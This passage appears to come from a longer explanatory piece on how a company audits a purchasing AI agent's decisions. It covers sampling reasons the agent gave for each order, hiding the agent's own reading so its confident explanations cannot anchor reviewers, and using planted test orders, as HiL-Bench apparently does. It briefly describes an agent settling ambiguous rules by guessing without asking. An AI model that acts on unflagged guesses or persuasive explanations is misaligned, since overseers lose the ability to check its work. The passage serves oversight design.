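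The review is more efficient if it concentrates on the weakest reasons. Suppose 40 of the 950 entries rest on the claim that only one reading was plausible. The head of procurement could read all 40, plus a random 60 of the other 910, and count each open decision among those 60 as about 15 when estimating the total. The review still needs the sample from the 910 because they include the orders where the agent noticed nothing.

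The head of procurement should see the rule and the facts of each order before seeing the agent's reading, since a confident explanation can make an open question look settled. It also helps to record, for each order, whether the rule's meaning was open and whether the agent's reading was right. The agent will have guessed correctly in some of the 20 missed cases, and a company that looks only for wrong orders will not find them. The same guess may be wrong under a later contract with different terms.

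Reviewing 100 decisions a year may take longer than answering the agent's 50 questions. An experienced buyer could review the sample first and forward any doubtful decisions to the head of procurement, as long as the buyer also forwards a few that seemed clear. The company can also mix in test orders with a known ambiguity, as *HiL-Bench* does, to check the agent without using the owner's time. But test orders cover only the ambiguities somebody has already thought of, so they can't replace the sample.
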